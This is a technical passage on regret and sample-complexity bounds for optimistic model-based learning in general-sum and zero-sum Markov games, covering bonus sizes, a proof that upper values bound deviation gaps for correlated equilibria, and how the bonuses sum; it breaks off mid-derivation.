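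A single agent does not have this problem. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), whose upper values must be at least the value of the best policy. That value is unknown but fixed by the environment, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. Their simpler bonus is $7HL/\sqrt N$, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor like $\iota$, and has no $S$ outside the logarithm. They explain that the bonus can be smaller because it bounds the error in an action's value, which is a single number, rather than in its $S$ transition probabilities.

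UCBVI's own upper values do depend on the data, and they enter the proof when Azar and colleagues bound the agent's total loss. They handle the difference between the upper value and the optimal value separately. This adds a term with $S^2$ to the bound, but the term grows with the number of episodes only through the logarithm. Before 2017, single-agent methods instead bounded the total error of the transition probabilities, as the general-sum proof still does. Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms for a single agent have since reached the best possible rate even when data are scarce.

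### How zero-sum games avoid the factor

In a two-player zero-sum game the policy also changes with the data, so the target is not fixed there either. Liu and colleagues found that most of it is. Let $V^\star$ be the equilibrium value of the game, which is the same for all Nash equilibria, and let $V^{\dagger,\nu}$ be the most that the first player can get against the second player's current policy $\nu$. They write

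$$V^{\dagger,\nu}=V^\star+\bigl(V^{\dagger,\nu}-V^\star\bigr).$$

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the first part by a term of order $H\sqrt{\iota/N}$. The second part depends on the data, but it is small whenever the learner already knows the game well. The upper value lies above $V^{\dagger,\nu}$ and the lower value lies below $V^\star$, so the remainder is at most $W=\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}$, which the learner can compute.

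The next task is to bound the error that $\hat P_h$ makes on a function no larger than $W$. For a single next state $s'$, Bernstein's inequality (a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account) bounds the error in its frequency by a constant times $\sqrt{\hat P_h(s')\,\iota/N}+\iota/N$. A geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean, so

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat P_h(s')\,\iota}{N}}\;\le\;\frac{\hat P_h(s')}{H}+\frac{H\iota}{N}.$$

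Multiplying by $W(s')$, which is at most $H$, and adding up over the $S$ next states gives a total error of at most

$$c\left(\frac1H\,\hat P_hW+\frac{H^2S\iota}{N}\right).$$

Nash-VI adds the first of these terms to the upper value as an *auxiliary bonus*, $\gamma=(c/H)\,\hat P_h(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1})$, and subtracts it from the lower value. The ordinary bonus is then $c\bigl(H\sqrt{\iota/N}+H^2S\iota/N\bigr)$. The number of states $S$ multiplies only the second term, which shrinks like $1/N$ and eventually becomes negligible. The auxiliary bonus inflates the difference between upper and lower values by a factor of about $1+c/H$ at each step, and the product of these factors over $H$ steps stays bounded.

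### Using the variance

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which the next state's value jumps between 0 and $H$. The value usually varies much less, so Nash-VI can replace $H\sqrt{\iota/N}$ with $\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2\iota/N}$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the next state's value under the learned model. The equilibrium value is unknown, so the learner computes the variance of the midpoint between the upper and lower values. Liu and colleagues show that this variance differs from that of $V^\star$ by at most $4H\,\hat P_hW$, and that the auxiliary bonus and the $1/N$ term together cover the resulting error.

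The saving comes from adding the one-step variances over an episode. On average, they sum to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2$ because the total lies between 0 and $H$. The average step therefore has a variance of at most $H$, although a single step's variance can be as large as $H^2$. This reduces a typical factor of $H$ in the bonus to $\sqrt H$, and since the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the bonus, the learner needs $H$ times fewer of them. Azar and colleagues introduced this idea for a single agent, using the variance of the upper values. They had to add a correction term because those values may have a smaller variance than the optimal value while the agent is still learning.

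The table compares the resulting bounds for two players with $A$ and $B$ actions. The middle column leaves out constants and logarithms. The last two columns give the full bounds with every constant set to 1, for $S=H=\iota=10$ and $A=B=4$. Their values for VI-ULCB assume one factor of $\iota$.

| Algorithm | Episodes, for small ε | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB (zero-sum) | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | 16 billion | 1.6 trillion |
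| Nash-VI, Hoeffding bonus (zero-sum) | $H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | 3.2 billion | 176 billion |
| Nash-VI, Bernstein bonus (zero-sum) | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | 1.8 billion | 32 billion |
| Multi-Nash-VI (general-sum) | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | 16 billion | 1.6 trillion |

These figures are guarantees for the worst possible game, and learning may go much faster in an ordinary one. The saving from the two devices together approaches a factor of $HS=100$ only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is a factor of 9, because the term with $H^2S\iota/N$ in the bonus adds $H^3S^2AB\,\iota^2/\varepsilon$ episodes. With the Bernstein bonus, this addition is smaller than the main term only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(S\iota)$, which is 0.01 here.

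For small $\varepsilon$, Nash-VI with the Bernstein bonus comes close to the best possible rate. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$, so the algorithm's rate differs from the bound only in having $AB$ in place of $A+B$.

### Why general-sum games keep the factor

Liu and colleagues state that neither the auxiliary bonus nor the Bernstein bonus applies to general-sum games, but do not say why. The reason may be that their zero-sum proof relies on a fixed function that lies between the lower and upper values in every episode. This keeps the data-dependent remainder no larger than the distance between those values. The equilibrium value of a zero-sum game has this property, but a general-sum game may have many equilibria with different values, and the solver can move from one to another as the data change.

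The crossing from the first section illustrates this. If the learner settles for a while on the equilibrium where the first driver always goes, that driver's upper and lower values both approach 1. If the learner switches in a later episode to the equilibrium where that driver always stops, both values approach 0.5. No single number lies between the bounds in both episodes. A fixed rule for choosing among equilibria might not help, because Xie and colleagues found that almost identical stage games can have equilibria with very different values.

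The obstacle seems harder to avoid for the auxiliary bonus than for the use of variances. The state-by-state bound above also implies an error of order $\sqrt{S\sigma^2\iota/N}+SH\iota/N$ for all functions $V$ at once, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $V$ under the learned model. A variance-based bonus that keeps the $\sqrt S$ factor might therefore still reduce the dependence on $H$. Liu and colleagues do not pursue this, and they list a rate linear in $S$ for general-sum games as an open problem.

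The larger factor also appears in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025), which extends optimistic Nash value iteration to players who each pursue several objectives. Its bonus for transitions is $H\sqrt{2SL/N}$, where $L$ is again a logarithmic factor. It also treats rewards as unknown, which requires an additional bonus of $\sqrt{2L/N}$. For $S=H=L=10$, the transition bonus is about $141/\sqrt N$ and the reward bonus about $4.5/\sqrt N$, so learning the rewards adds little to the total.

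*Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) removes the product of all players' action counts from the bound but not the second factor of $S$. Its rates are $H^6S^2A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ for a CCE and $H^6S^2A_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ for a CE, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any player has. Both rates are for policies that depend only on the step and the state. For such policies, the extra $S$ can remain even if the method does not model joint actions.

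In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025), the players also guard against a shift in the transition probabilities. The bound on the error at each step has $1/P_{\min}$ under the square root, where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability, and no explicit $S$. If all $S$ states can follow a joint action, at least one has a probability of $1/S$ or less, so $1/P_{\min}$ is at least $S$.

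Some *model-free* methods, which update their value estimates directly and keep no learned model, do have linear rates. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* reports that Song and others reached a rate linear in $S$ for general-sum games in 2021 with V-learning, a method whose policies also depend on the history of play. The same paper proposes a model-free algorithm that finds a CCE within a bound of $H^4S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ single transitions, or $H^3S\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. It proves the zero-sum case in detail, then extends the main lemmas to general-sum games by analogy and omits their proofs. This extension is not routine, because the algorithm never lets a state's upper value rise, which is unsafe when the learner can move to a different equilibrium, as at the crossing. The second bound is therefore less certain, and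 neither result settles the question for learned models.

Attaching the bonus to a whole policy instead of to each joint action can also shrink it. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) does this for previously collected data. Suppose that a policy mixes equally over 16 joint actions with 100 visits each. Averaging 16 separate bonuses gives a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{100}=0.1$. But the 16 errors are independent and partly cancel, so the error of the average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1600}=0.025$. In general-sum games, the smaller bonus lets the paper's bound grow with the sum of the players' action counts instead of the product. Multi-Nash-VI cannot simply adopt such a bonus, because it needs a payoff for every joint action before it can compute the policy.

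### The bonus in numbers

With $S=H=\iota=10$ and $c=1$, the general-sum bonus is $\sqrt{10\cdot100\cdot10/N}=100/\sqrt N$. No value can exceed 10, so a joint action needs more than 100 visits before its data can lower its upper value. The bonus falls to 1 after 10,000 visits and to 0.1 after a million. Every joint action has its own count at each state and step, and the bonuses from all ten steps add up. A more realistic $\iota$ of 20 would double the number of visits needed in each case.

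Much of this size comes from rounding up in the proof, which replaces the sum $S\ln2+\iota$ with the product $S\iota$. For the same numbers, the sum gives $29/\sqrt N$. The following table compares both forms with the bonuses for settings where the target is fixed or nearly so. It omits the auxiliary bonus and sets the unspecified constants to 1.

| Visits | General-sum, product form | General-sum, sum form | Nash-VI, Hoeffding | UCBVI |
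|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 103 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.92 | 11 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.092 | 0.20 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.70 |

The methods with better rates have larger bonuses over most of this range. The Nash-VI bonus drops below the product form only after about 21,000 visits, because of its $H^2S\iota/N$ term. The UCBVI bonus is larger because it has an explicit factor of 7 and its logarithm is outside the square root. The constants therefore matter more than the factor $\sqrt S$ in a game with only ten states, though $\sqrt S$ matters much more when there are thousands.

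Anyone running the algorithm can therefore reduce the bonus considerably without giving up the guarantee. They can use the sum form and replace $H$ in the bonus with $H-h$, the most that a player can still earn after step $h$. With this change, the last step needs no bonus if the rewards are known, because there is no later value to estimate. If only a few states can follow a given joint action, and this is known beforehand, their number can replace $S$. If the environment behaves the same way at every step, as in the setting of Azar and colleagues, the learner can pool its visits across steps, which raises the counts by a factor of up to $H$.

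If the constant is chosen by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the fastest learning, it may end up below the proved size. The upper values may then fall below the best-deviation values, so the certificate is no longer guaranteed to bound the deviation gap, and the bound on the number of episodes no longer applies.

For example, suppose obeying is worth 0.5 to a player, while a deviation leads to a state worth 8 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to nothing, so it is worth 0.8 on average. After 20 trials of the deviation, there is a 12% chance that the good state has never come up, in which case the learned model values the deviation at 0. The sum form of the bonus adds 6.5, so the learner keeps testing the deviation. The product form with $c=0.01$ adds only 0.22, so the deviation looks worse than obeying and the learner may never try it again. As visits to the recommended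 joint action accumulate, the certificate shrinks towards zero, although the true gap is 0.3.

A compromise is to explore with a small constant in the bonus and use the full bonus to check the final policy. The check is valid because the bound with $\sqrt S$ holds for every policy, however the learner arrived at it. The check may fail for lack of data, but it will wrongly approve a policy only with small probability $p$.

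## Proving that the upper values cover every deviation

In every episode the learner computes a policy $\pi$ from inflated values. The certificate bounds the deviation gap of $\pi$ only if no player can expect more than its upper value by deviating from $\pi$. Liu and colleagues prove this condition for correlated equilibria in Lemma 40 of their paper, by backward induction from the last step, using the equilibrium property once at each state.

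### The statement

The best-deviation value $D^{\pi}_{h,i}(s)$ needs a counterpart for joint actions. Let

$$D^{\pi}_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)=r_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)+P_hD^{\pi}_{h+1,i}(s,\mathbf a)$$

be what player $i$ can expect if the players take joint action $\mathbf a$ at step $h$ and player $i$ then modifies its recommendations as well as it can from step $h+1$ onwards. With probability at least $1-p$, the following inequalities hold in every episode, for every player, step, state and joint action, where $\pi$ is the policy computed in that episode:

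$$\overline Q_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)\ge D^{\pi}_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a),\qquad \underline Q_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)\le Q^{\pi}_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a),$$

$$\overline V_{h,i}(s)\ge D^{\pi}_{h,i}(s),\qquad\quad\;\; \underline V_{h,i}(s)\le V^{\pi}_{h,i}(s).$$

Subtracting the two inequalities for $V$ at the start state gives

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\pi)=\max_i\bigl(D^{\pi}_{1,i}-V^{\pi}_{1,i}\bigr)(s_1)\le\max_i\bigl(\overline V_{1,i}-\underline V_{1,i}\bigr)(s_1),$$

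and the right-hand side is the certificate. The inequalities also hold for joint actions that $\pi$ never recommends but a deviating player may bring about.

### The proof, from the last step backwards

The bonus $\beta$ includes a factor of $\sqrt S$. With probability at least $1-p$, the learned model $\hat P_h$ satisfies $|(\hat P_h-P_h)V|\le\beta$ simultaneously for all functions $V$ between 0 and $H$ and at every state, joint action, step and visit count. The rest of the proof assumes this bound, is deterministic, and holds for all players and episodes.

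At step $H+1$ every value is 0, so the inequalities for $V$ hold there. Now assume that they hold at step $h+1$, and consider a joint action $\mathbf a$ at step $h$. If the players have never taken it, or if the cap applies, its upper value is $H$. No player can collect more than $H$ in total, so $H$ is at least $D^{\pi}_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)$. (The written proof of Liu and colleagues leaves out this case.) Otherwise the difference splits into the same three terms that determined the size of the bonus:

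$$\overline Q_{h,i}-D^{\pi}_{h,i}=\hat P_h\bigl(\overline V_{h+1,i}-D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}\bigr)+(\hat P_h-P_h)D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}+\beta .$$

By assumption, $\overline V_{h+1,i}-D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}$ is non-negative in every state, so its average under $\hat P_h$ is too. The error $(\hat P_h-P_h)D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}$ is at least $-\beta$ because $D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}$ lies between 0 and $H$. The whole expression is therefore at least 0.

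The proof then moves from joint actions to the state. Let $\phi$ range over all rules that replace each action of player $i$ by another or the same one. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\overline V_{h,i}(s)&=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\overline Q_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)\\&=\max_{\phi}\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\overline Q_{h,i}\bigl(s,\phi(a_i),\mathbf a_{-i}\bigr)\\&\ge\max_{\phi}\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s)\,D^{\pi}_{h,i}\bigl(s,\phi(a_i),\mathbf a_{-i}\bigr)=D^{\pi}_{h,i}(s).\end{aligned}$$

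The first line defines the upper value. The second holds because $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ is a CE of the stage game with payoffs $\overline Q_{h,i}$, so no replacement rule raises player $i$'s average payoff, and the rule that changes nothing attains it. The inequality in the third line holds because $\overline Q_{h,i}$ is at least $D^{\pi}_{h,i}$ for every joint action, so each rule's average payoff, and therefore the maximum over rules, is at least as high under $\overline Q_{h,i}$ as under $D^{\pi}_{h,i}$. The final equality is the backward equation for the best-deviation value.

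The upper values determine $\pi$ and must also bound a quantity that depends on $\pi$. This is not circular, because $D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}$ depends only on the policy from step $h+1$ onwards, which the learner has already fixed when it reaches step $h$.

The proof for the lower values is similar but does not need an equilibrium. If the learner has raised a lower value to 0, or left it there for lack of visits, it is no greater than $Q^{\pi}_{h,i}$, because rewards are never negative. Otherwise

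$$Q^{\pi}_{h,i}-\underline Q_{h,i}=\hat P_h\bigl(V^{\pi}_{h+1,i}-\underline V_{h+1,i}\bigr)+(P_h-\hat P_h)V^{\pi}_{h+1,i}+\beta\ge0 .$$

Averaging both $\underline Q_{h,i}$ and $Q^{\pi}_{h,i}$ over $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ gives $\underline V_{h,i}\le V^{\pi}_{h,i}$. This would be true of any policy.

The learner has to apply the cap before it solves the stage game. Suppose $H=10$ and player 2, who is indifferent, plays each of two actions half of the time. Before capping, player 1's upper values are 18 and 2 for action A, and 9 and 9 for action B. A has the higher average, 10 against 9, but the cap reduces 18 to 10, which lowers A's average to 6. A learner that solves the game first and caps the table afterwards would give player 1 an upper value of 6, although switching to B may be worth up to 9.

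### Other equilibria, and the case of a single agent

The proofs for CCEs and Nash equilibria (Lemmas 39 and 38) replace $D^{\pi}$ with $V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$, the value of the best policy that player $i$ could follow on its own. This value also lies between 0 and $H$, so the same bonus covers the error. The only other change is in the line that uses the equilibrium property.

| Subroutine | What it ensures at state $s$ | Deviations covered |
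|---|---|---|
| CE | $\overline V_{h,i}(s)=\max_{\phi}\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\overline Q_{h,i}(s,\phi(a_i),\mathbf a_{-i})$ | All strategy modifications |
| CCE | $\overline V_{h,i}(s)\ge\max_{b}\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\overline Q_{h,i}(s,b,\mathbf a_{-i})$ | All policies of the player's own |
| Nash | $\overline V_{h,i}(s)=\max_{b}\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\overline Q_{h,i}(s,b,\mathbf a_{-i})$ | All policies of the player's own |

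The CCE line is an inequality because a player can earn strictly more by obeying a CCE than by playing any fixed action, as in the altered traffic light example. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomize independently, so player $i$'s average payoff cannot exceed that of its best fixed action.

The corresponding proof for a single agent is shorter. The upper values of UCBVI only have to cover the optimal value $V^\star$. The agent always picks the action with the highest upper value, so if $a^\star$ is the action that is really optimal,

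$$\overline V_h(s)=\max_a\overline Q_h(s,a)\ge\overline Q_h(s,a^\star)\ge Q^\star_h(s,a^\star)=V^\star_h(s).$$

The agent's current policy does not appear on the right-hand side because it drops out of the lemma for games when there is only one player. The best modification of any policy then replaces every recommendation with the optimal action, so $D^{\pi}$ equals $V^\star$ whatever $\pi$ is. With several players, $D^{\pi}$ still depends on the others' part of $\pi$, so the quantity that the upper values must cover changes whenever the learner computes a new policy.

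### Which deviations the lemma covers

Liu and colleagues' strategy modifications depend only on the step, the state and the current recommendation. A player could also respond to what happened earlier in the episode. Cai and colleagues' broader definition allows this, as do the definitions in *V-Learning* and *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021).

Against the policies that Multi-Nash-VI computes, memory does not help. These are *Markov policies*: they depend only on the step and the state, and draw new random numbers at every step. Suppose that player $i$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and has just received the recommendation $a_i$. The others' recommendations then have the distribution

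$$\frac{\pi_h(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}\mid s)}{\sum_{\mathbf a'_{-i}}\pi_h(a_i,\mathbf a'_{-i}\mid s)},$$

whatever happened before. If player $i$ plays $b$, its reward and the next state depend only on $s$, $b$ and the others' actions, and its next recommendation depends only on the next state. Player $i$ therefore faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem in which the pair $(s,a_i)$ serves as the state. Such a problem always has an optimal rule that is deterministic and depends only on the step and the pair $(s,a_i)$. That rule is a strategy modification in the sense of Liu and colleagues, so the lemma also covers modifications that use memory or additional randomness.

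Memory can help if the players draw one of several policies at the start of an episode and then stick to it. Suppose an episode has two steps, and another player tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to play left at both or right at both. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 at each step where it matches that action. If its rule depends only on the step and the state, its total reward is 1 on average. If it remembers the first step, it knows what to play at the second, and its average total rises to 1.5. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) notes more generally that the best reply to a sequence of Markov policies need not be Markov.

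This affects the notion of CE used by Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022) in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games*. Their replacement rules depend only on the state and the player's own action, and their equilibrium is a distribution over policies collected during learning. Cai and colleagues point out that these rules are a strict subset of the rules they use themselves, so they define a weaker equilibrium. For a single Markov policy the difference disappears, because both sets of rules give the same best-deviation value.

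The lemma extends to a random choice among the $K$ policies that Multi-Nash-VI computed. If the players draw one of these policies before an episode, a deviating player who does not know which one they drew cannot do better than a player who does. The lemma bounds the informed player's value under each policy, so the average of the $K$ upper values bounds the uninformed player's value. Policies learned by other methods may lack this property, because they may be far from equilibrium individually and form an equilibrium only on average.

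In an *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, a player who departs from a recommendation receives no more of them. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) generalizes this by letting a player depart $K$ times before the recommendations stop, so the equilibrium becomes stricter as $K$ grows. The paper studies games with hidden information, but the same rule can apply to a Markov game. The modifications of Liu and colleagues then correspond to the strictest case, since the player keeps receiving recommendations at all $H$ steps however often it disobeys. Players who lose access to recommendations have fewer options, so the lemma covers them as well.

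The proof does not cover players who learn their future recommendations in advance. In a *normal-form correlated equilibrium*, an intermediary draws an action for every player at every step and state before play begins, and privately tells each player its entire policy. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) use a small example in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* to show why computing a CE at each state is not enough in this setting. Player 1 can stop and receive 1.25, or enter a state where both players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are swapped, and if they choose differently, both get 0.

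Recommending Bach to both players or Stravinsky to both, each with probability one half, is a CE of the second step. It is worth 1.5 to player 1, so the backward computation recommends entering. But if player 1 sees the second-step recommendation before deciding whether to enter, player 1 will enter before Bach and stop before Stravinsky, since stopping is worth 1.25 and entering before Stravinsky is worth only 1. This deviation is worth $\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot1.25=1.625$. If the learner knew the game perfectly and used no bonus, its upper value for player 1 would be 1.5, too low to cover the deviation. An intermediary who relies on the lemma must therefore reveal the recommendations one step at a time.

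Anagnostides and colleagues restore the backward computation with a *constant-expectation correlated equilibrium*, a CE in which a player's expected payoff from obeying is the same after every recommendation. Knowing a recommendation early therefore gives the player no reason to seek out or avoid a state. Their algorithm assumes a known game and runs in polynomial time only if the number of players is fixed.

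The upper-value proof appears to carry over to a learner that uses this kind of equilibrium in its stage games. By the CE property, no replacement is better than obeying, whatever the recommendation. By constant expectation, the upper value of obeying is the same for every recommendation, so it equals $\overline V_{h,i}(s)$. The bonus already covers all functions between 0 and $H$, including the best-deviation value of a player who knows its whole policy. This extension is an inference from the two proofs, since Anagnostides and colleagues do not consider learning from play.

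### Mistakes that break the proof

If the bonus is sized for a fixed target and omits the factor $\sqrt S$, the sign of $(\hat P_h-P_h)D^{\pi}_{h+1,i}+\beta$ is not proved, so a policy can pass the certificate even though a player would gain by deviating from it. A common way to handle data-dependent targets is to prove the bound for a finite grid of functions that closely approximates every possible target. Xie and colleagues note that such a grid is easy to build for a finite table of values. The grid doesn't remove the factor, though, because the number of grid points is exponential in $S$, which makes its logarithm proportional to $S$.

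The smaller bonus is safe at step $H-1$ if the rewards are known and the learner uses them directly as the upper values of all joint actions at step $H$, whether or not it has tried them. The stage games at step $H$ then don't depend on the data. If the solver also always returns the same equilibrium for the same game, $D^{\pi}_{H,i}$ is a fixed function, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. At earlier steps, the target still depends on the data.

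Another mistake is to compute a CCE at each state and report the result as a CE. A CCE only ensures that the upper value is at least the average payoff of every fixed action, while the proof requires this for every replacement rule. In the altered traffic light, a one-step game with known rewards, the learner needs no bonus and the upper and lower values coincide, so the certificate is 0 even though the CE gap is 0.1. More data would not reveal the error. Computing a CE when only a CCE is required is harmless, because every CE is a CCE.

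The proof fails if the learner computes the equilibrium from the plain estimates $r_{h,i}+\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1,i}$ and adds the bonuses afterwards, because different joint actions have different bonuses. Suppose that a player's recommended action has an estimate of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.01, while a rarely tried alternative has an estimate of 0.4, a bonus of 0.3 and a true value of 0.6. The recommended action has the higher plain estimate, so $\pi$ gives the alternative no weight, and the player's upper value at this state is 0.51. The alternative's upper value of 0.7 is correct but has no effect. The learner misses a gain of about 0.1 and has no reason to try the alternative again.

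Liu and colleagues use plain estimates in another algorithm, *Multi-VI-Zero*, which explores without rewards before it computes an equilibrium. Its proof bounds the error at each state by the largest uncertainty of any joint action, including those that the equilibrium never uses, so the exploring players seek out the joint actions with the greatest uncertainty. In Multi-Nash-VI, the certificate averages over the joint actions that $\pi$ uses, which is valid only if $\pi$ is an equilibrium of the upper values.

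The upper and lower values must also refer to the same policy. If the learner averages the lower values over another policy $\rho$, the result bounds the value of $\rho$ from below, and the certificate compares deviations from one policy with obedience to another. Suppose the upper value at the crossing comes from the equilibrium in which the first driver always stops, and the lower value from the one in which that driver always goes. With complete data, the difference for the first driver is $0.5-1=-0.5$. In a larger game, such an error could cancel out a real gain from deviating, so the learner would accept a poor policy.

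Xie and colleagues describe a related problem that can arise in two-player zero-sum games when each player chooses separately from its own optimistic table. In the following stage game, player 1 maximizes the payoff and player 2 minimizes it. Each cell shows the upper value, then the lower value.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
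| **Player 1 plays down** | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Player 1 looks at the upper values and chooses up, which guarantees 0.5, while down might give only 0.1. Player 2 looks at the lower values and chooses left, where player 1 gets at most 0.3 instead of 0.5. The upper value of up and left is 0.5, but player 1 could switch to down, which may be worth as much as 0.9 against left, so 0.5 is not a valid upper bound on player 1's best deviation. Solving for one joint distribution avoids this problem because the equilibrium constraints compare each player's alternatives with what the other player will do.

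## Adding up the bonuses from the last step to the first

A certificate that stayed at $H$ would be a valid but useless bound on the deviation gap, so Liu and colleagues also prove that the certificates become small after enough episodes. They track the difference between the upper and lower values from the last step back to the first, write it as a sum of bonuses, and bound that sum over many episodes.

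### The distance at one step

Write $W_{h,i}(s)=\overline V_{h,i}(s)-\underline V_{h,i}(s)$ for the distance between player $i$'s upper and lower value. The learner computes both values of a joint action from the same reward and the same learned model, then adds $\beta$ to one and subtracts it from the other. In the difference the reward cancels:

$$\overline Q_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)-\underline Q_{h,i}(s,\mathbf a)\;\le\;\min\bigl\{\hat P_hW_{h+1,i}(s,\mathbf a)+2\beta,\;H\bigr\}.$$

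This is an inequality because the caps at 0 and $H$ can only bring the two values closer together. In the earlier example with a bonus of 0.7, the upper value was 3.95 and the lower value 0.55. Their distance of 3.4 is the average distance of 2 at the next step plus two bonuses of 0.7.

The learner averages the upper and lower values over the same policy, so $W_{h,i}(s)$ is the average of these differences over the joint actions that $\pi$ plays in state $s$. Inserting the inequality for step 2 into the one for step 1, then the one for step 3, and so on, gives

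$$W_{1,i}(s_1)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\hat P,\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\min\{2\beta_h,H\}\Bigr],$$

where $\beta_h$ is the bonus of the joint action taken at step $h$. The expectation is over an imagined episode in which the players follow $\pi$ and the learned model supplies the next states. If the imagined episode reaches a joint action that nobody has tried, it can stop there with a charge of $H$, which covers all later steps as well.

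The right-hand side is the same for every player, because the rewards have cancelled and the players share their visit counts. It therefore also bounds the certificate, and taking the maximum over players does not make the bound any larger.

### Why unplayed deviations add nothing

The sum includes bonuses only for joint actions that $\pi$ plays. This may seem wrong, since the certificate is supposed to bound the gain from deviating, and a deviation can lead to joint actions that $\pi$ never plays. The sum omits the bonuses for those actions, which may be large.

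The bonuses for deviations have already had their effect in the stage game. Suppose that $\pi$ recommends a single joint action in some state, with an upper value of 5 and a lower value of 4.8 for player 1. If player 1 deviates, the players take a joint action they have rarely tried, which has a plain estimate of 1 and a bonus of 3. Its upper value is 4 and its lower value is 0, so its value is very uncertain. But deviating is still worth at most 4, while obeying is worth at least 4.8. The uncertainty about the deviation therefore doesn't add to the distance at this state, which is only $5 - 4.8 = 0.2$.

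If the bonus were 4.5, the deviation would have an upper value of 5.5 and the recommendation would violate an equilibrium constraint, so the solver would have to choose another distribution. It might recommend the tempting joint action, which would add that action's large distance to the sum. Or it could change what the other players do so that player 1 no longer has a reason to switch. In both cases, the sum includes only the bonuses of joint actions in the chosen policy.

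The same reasoning covers deviations that benefit a player only after several steps. The upper value of a deviation includes the upper values of the states it leads to, which include the bonuses there. So when the solver compares deviating with obeying, it already accounts for all the uncertainty along the deviating player's path. If the policy were not an equilibrium of the upper values, one would have to follow that path separately and add up its bonuses.

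### From the learned model to the real environment

The learner can compute the expected sum of bonuses above because it knows $\hat P$. But visit counts grow only when the players act in the real environment, where they may reach some states more or less often than in the learned model. To show that the bonuses shrink, the proof has to replace $\hat P$ with $P$.

The distance $W_{h+1,i}$ always lies between 0 and $H$, and the general-sum bonus covers the error of the learned model for every function in that range. Hence $\hat P_hW_{h+1,i}\le P_hW_{h+1,i}+\beta$, and the price of the replacement is one more bonus per step:

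$$W_{1,i}(s_1)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{P,\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\min\{3\beta_h,H\}\Bigr].$$

This step needs the factor $\sqrt S$ in the bonus just as the upper-value proof does, because $W_{h+1,i}$ depends on the data too.

It also needs the cap at $H$. Liu and colleagues work with a single quantity for all players, which they define backwards by

$$\widetilde Q_h(s,\mathbf a)=\hat P_h\widetilde V_{h+1}(s,\mathbf a)+2\beta,\qquad \widetilde V_h(s)=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\widetilde Q_h(s,\mathbf a).$$

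This is equation (42) in the February 2021 preprint. It has no cap, so $\widetilde V$ can be much larger than $H$. With $S=H=\iota=10$ and $c=1$, a joint action with one visit has a bonus of 100, so $\widetilde V$ can reach 200 at the last step alone. The error of the learned model grows in proportion to the range of the function it averages. For a function that reaches 200 instead of 10, the bound on the error is $20\beta$, but the next line of the proof uses $\beta$. The proof later uses a bound on random fluctuations that also requires a limited range.

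A simple repair is to define $\widetilde Q_h$ as the minimum of $H$ and the expression above. This still bounds every player's distance, since no distance exceeds $H$. Then $\widetilde V$ lies between 0 and $H$, so the remaining steps are valid. The algorithm and the theorem stay the same.

### Errors that multiply instead of adding

In two-player zero-sum games, the smaller ordinary bonus of Nash-VI does not cover the replacement of $\hat P$ by $P$. That error and the auxiliary bonus each add a small fraction of the distance at the next step, so the distance at one step is at most

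$$\Bigl(1+\frac cH\Bigr)P_hW_{h+1}+c'\Bigl(H\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{N}}+\frac{H^2S\iota}{N}\Bigr)$$

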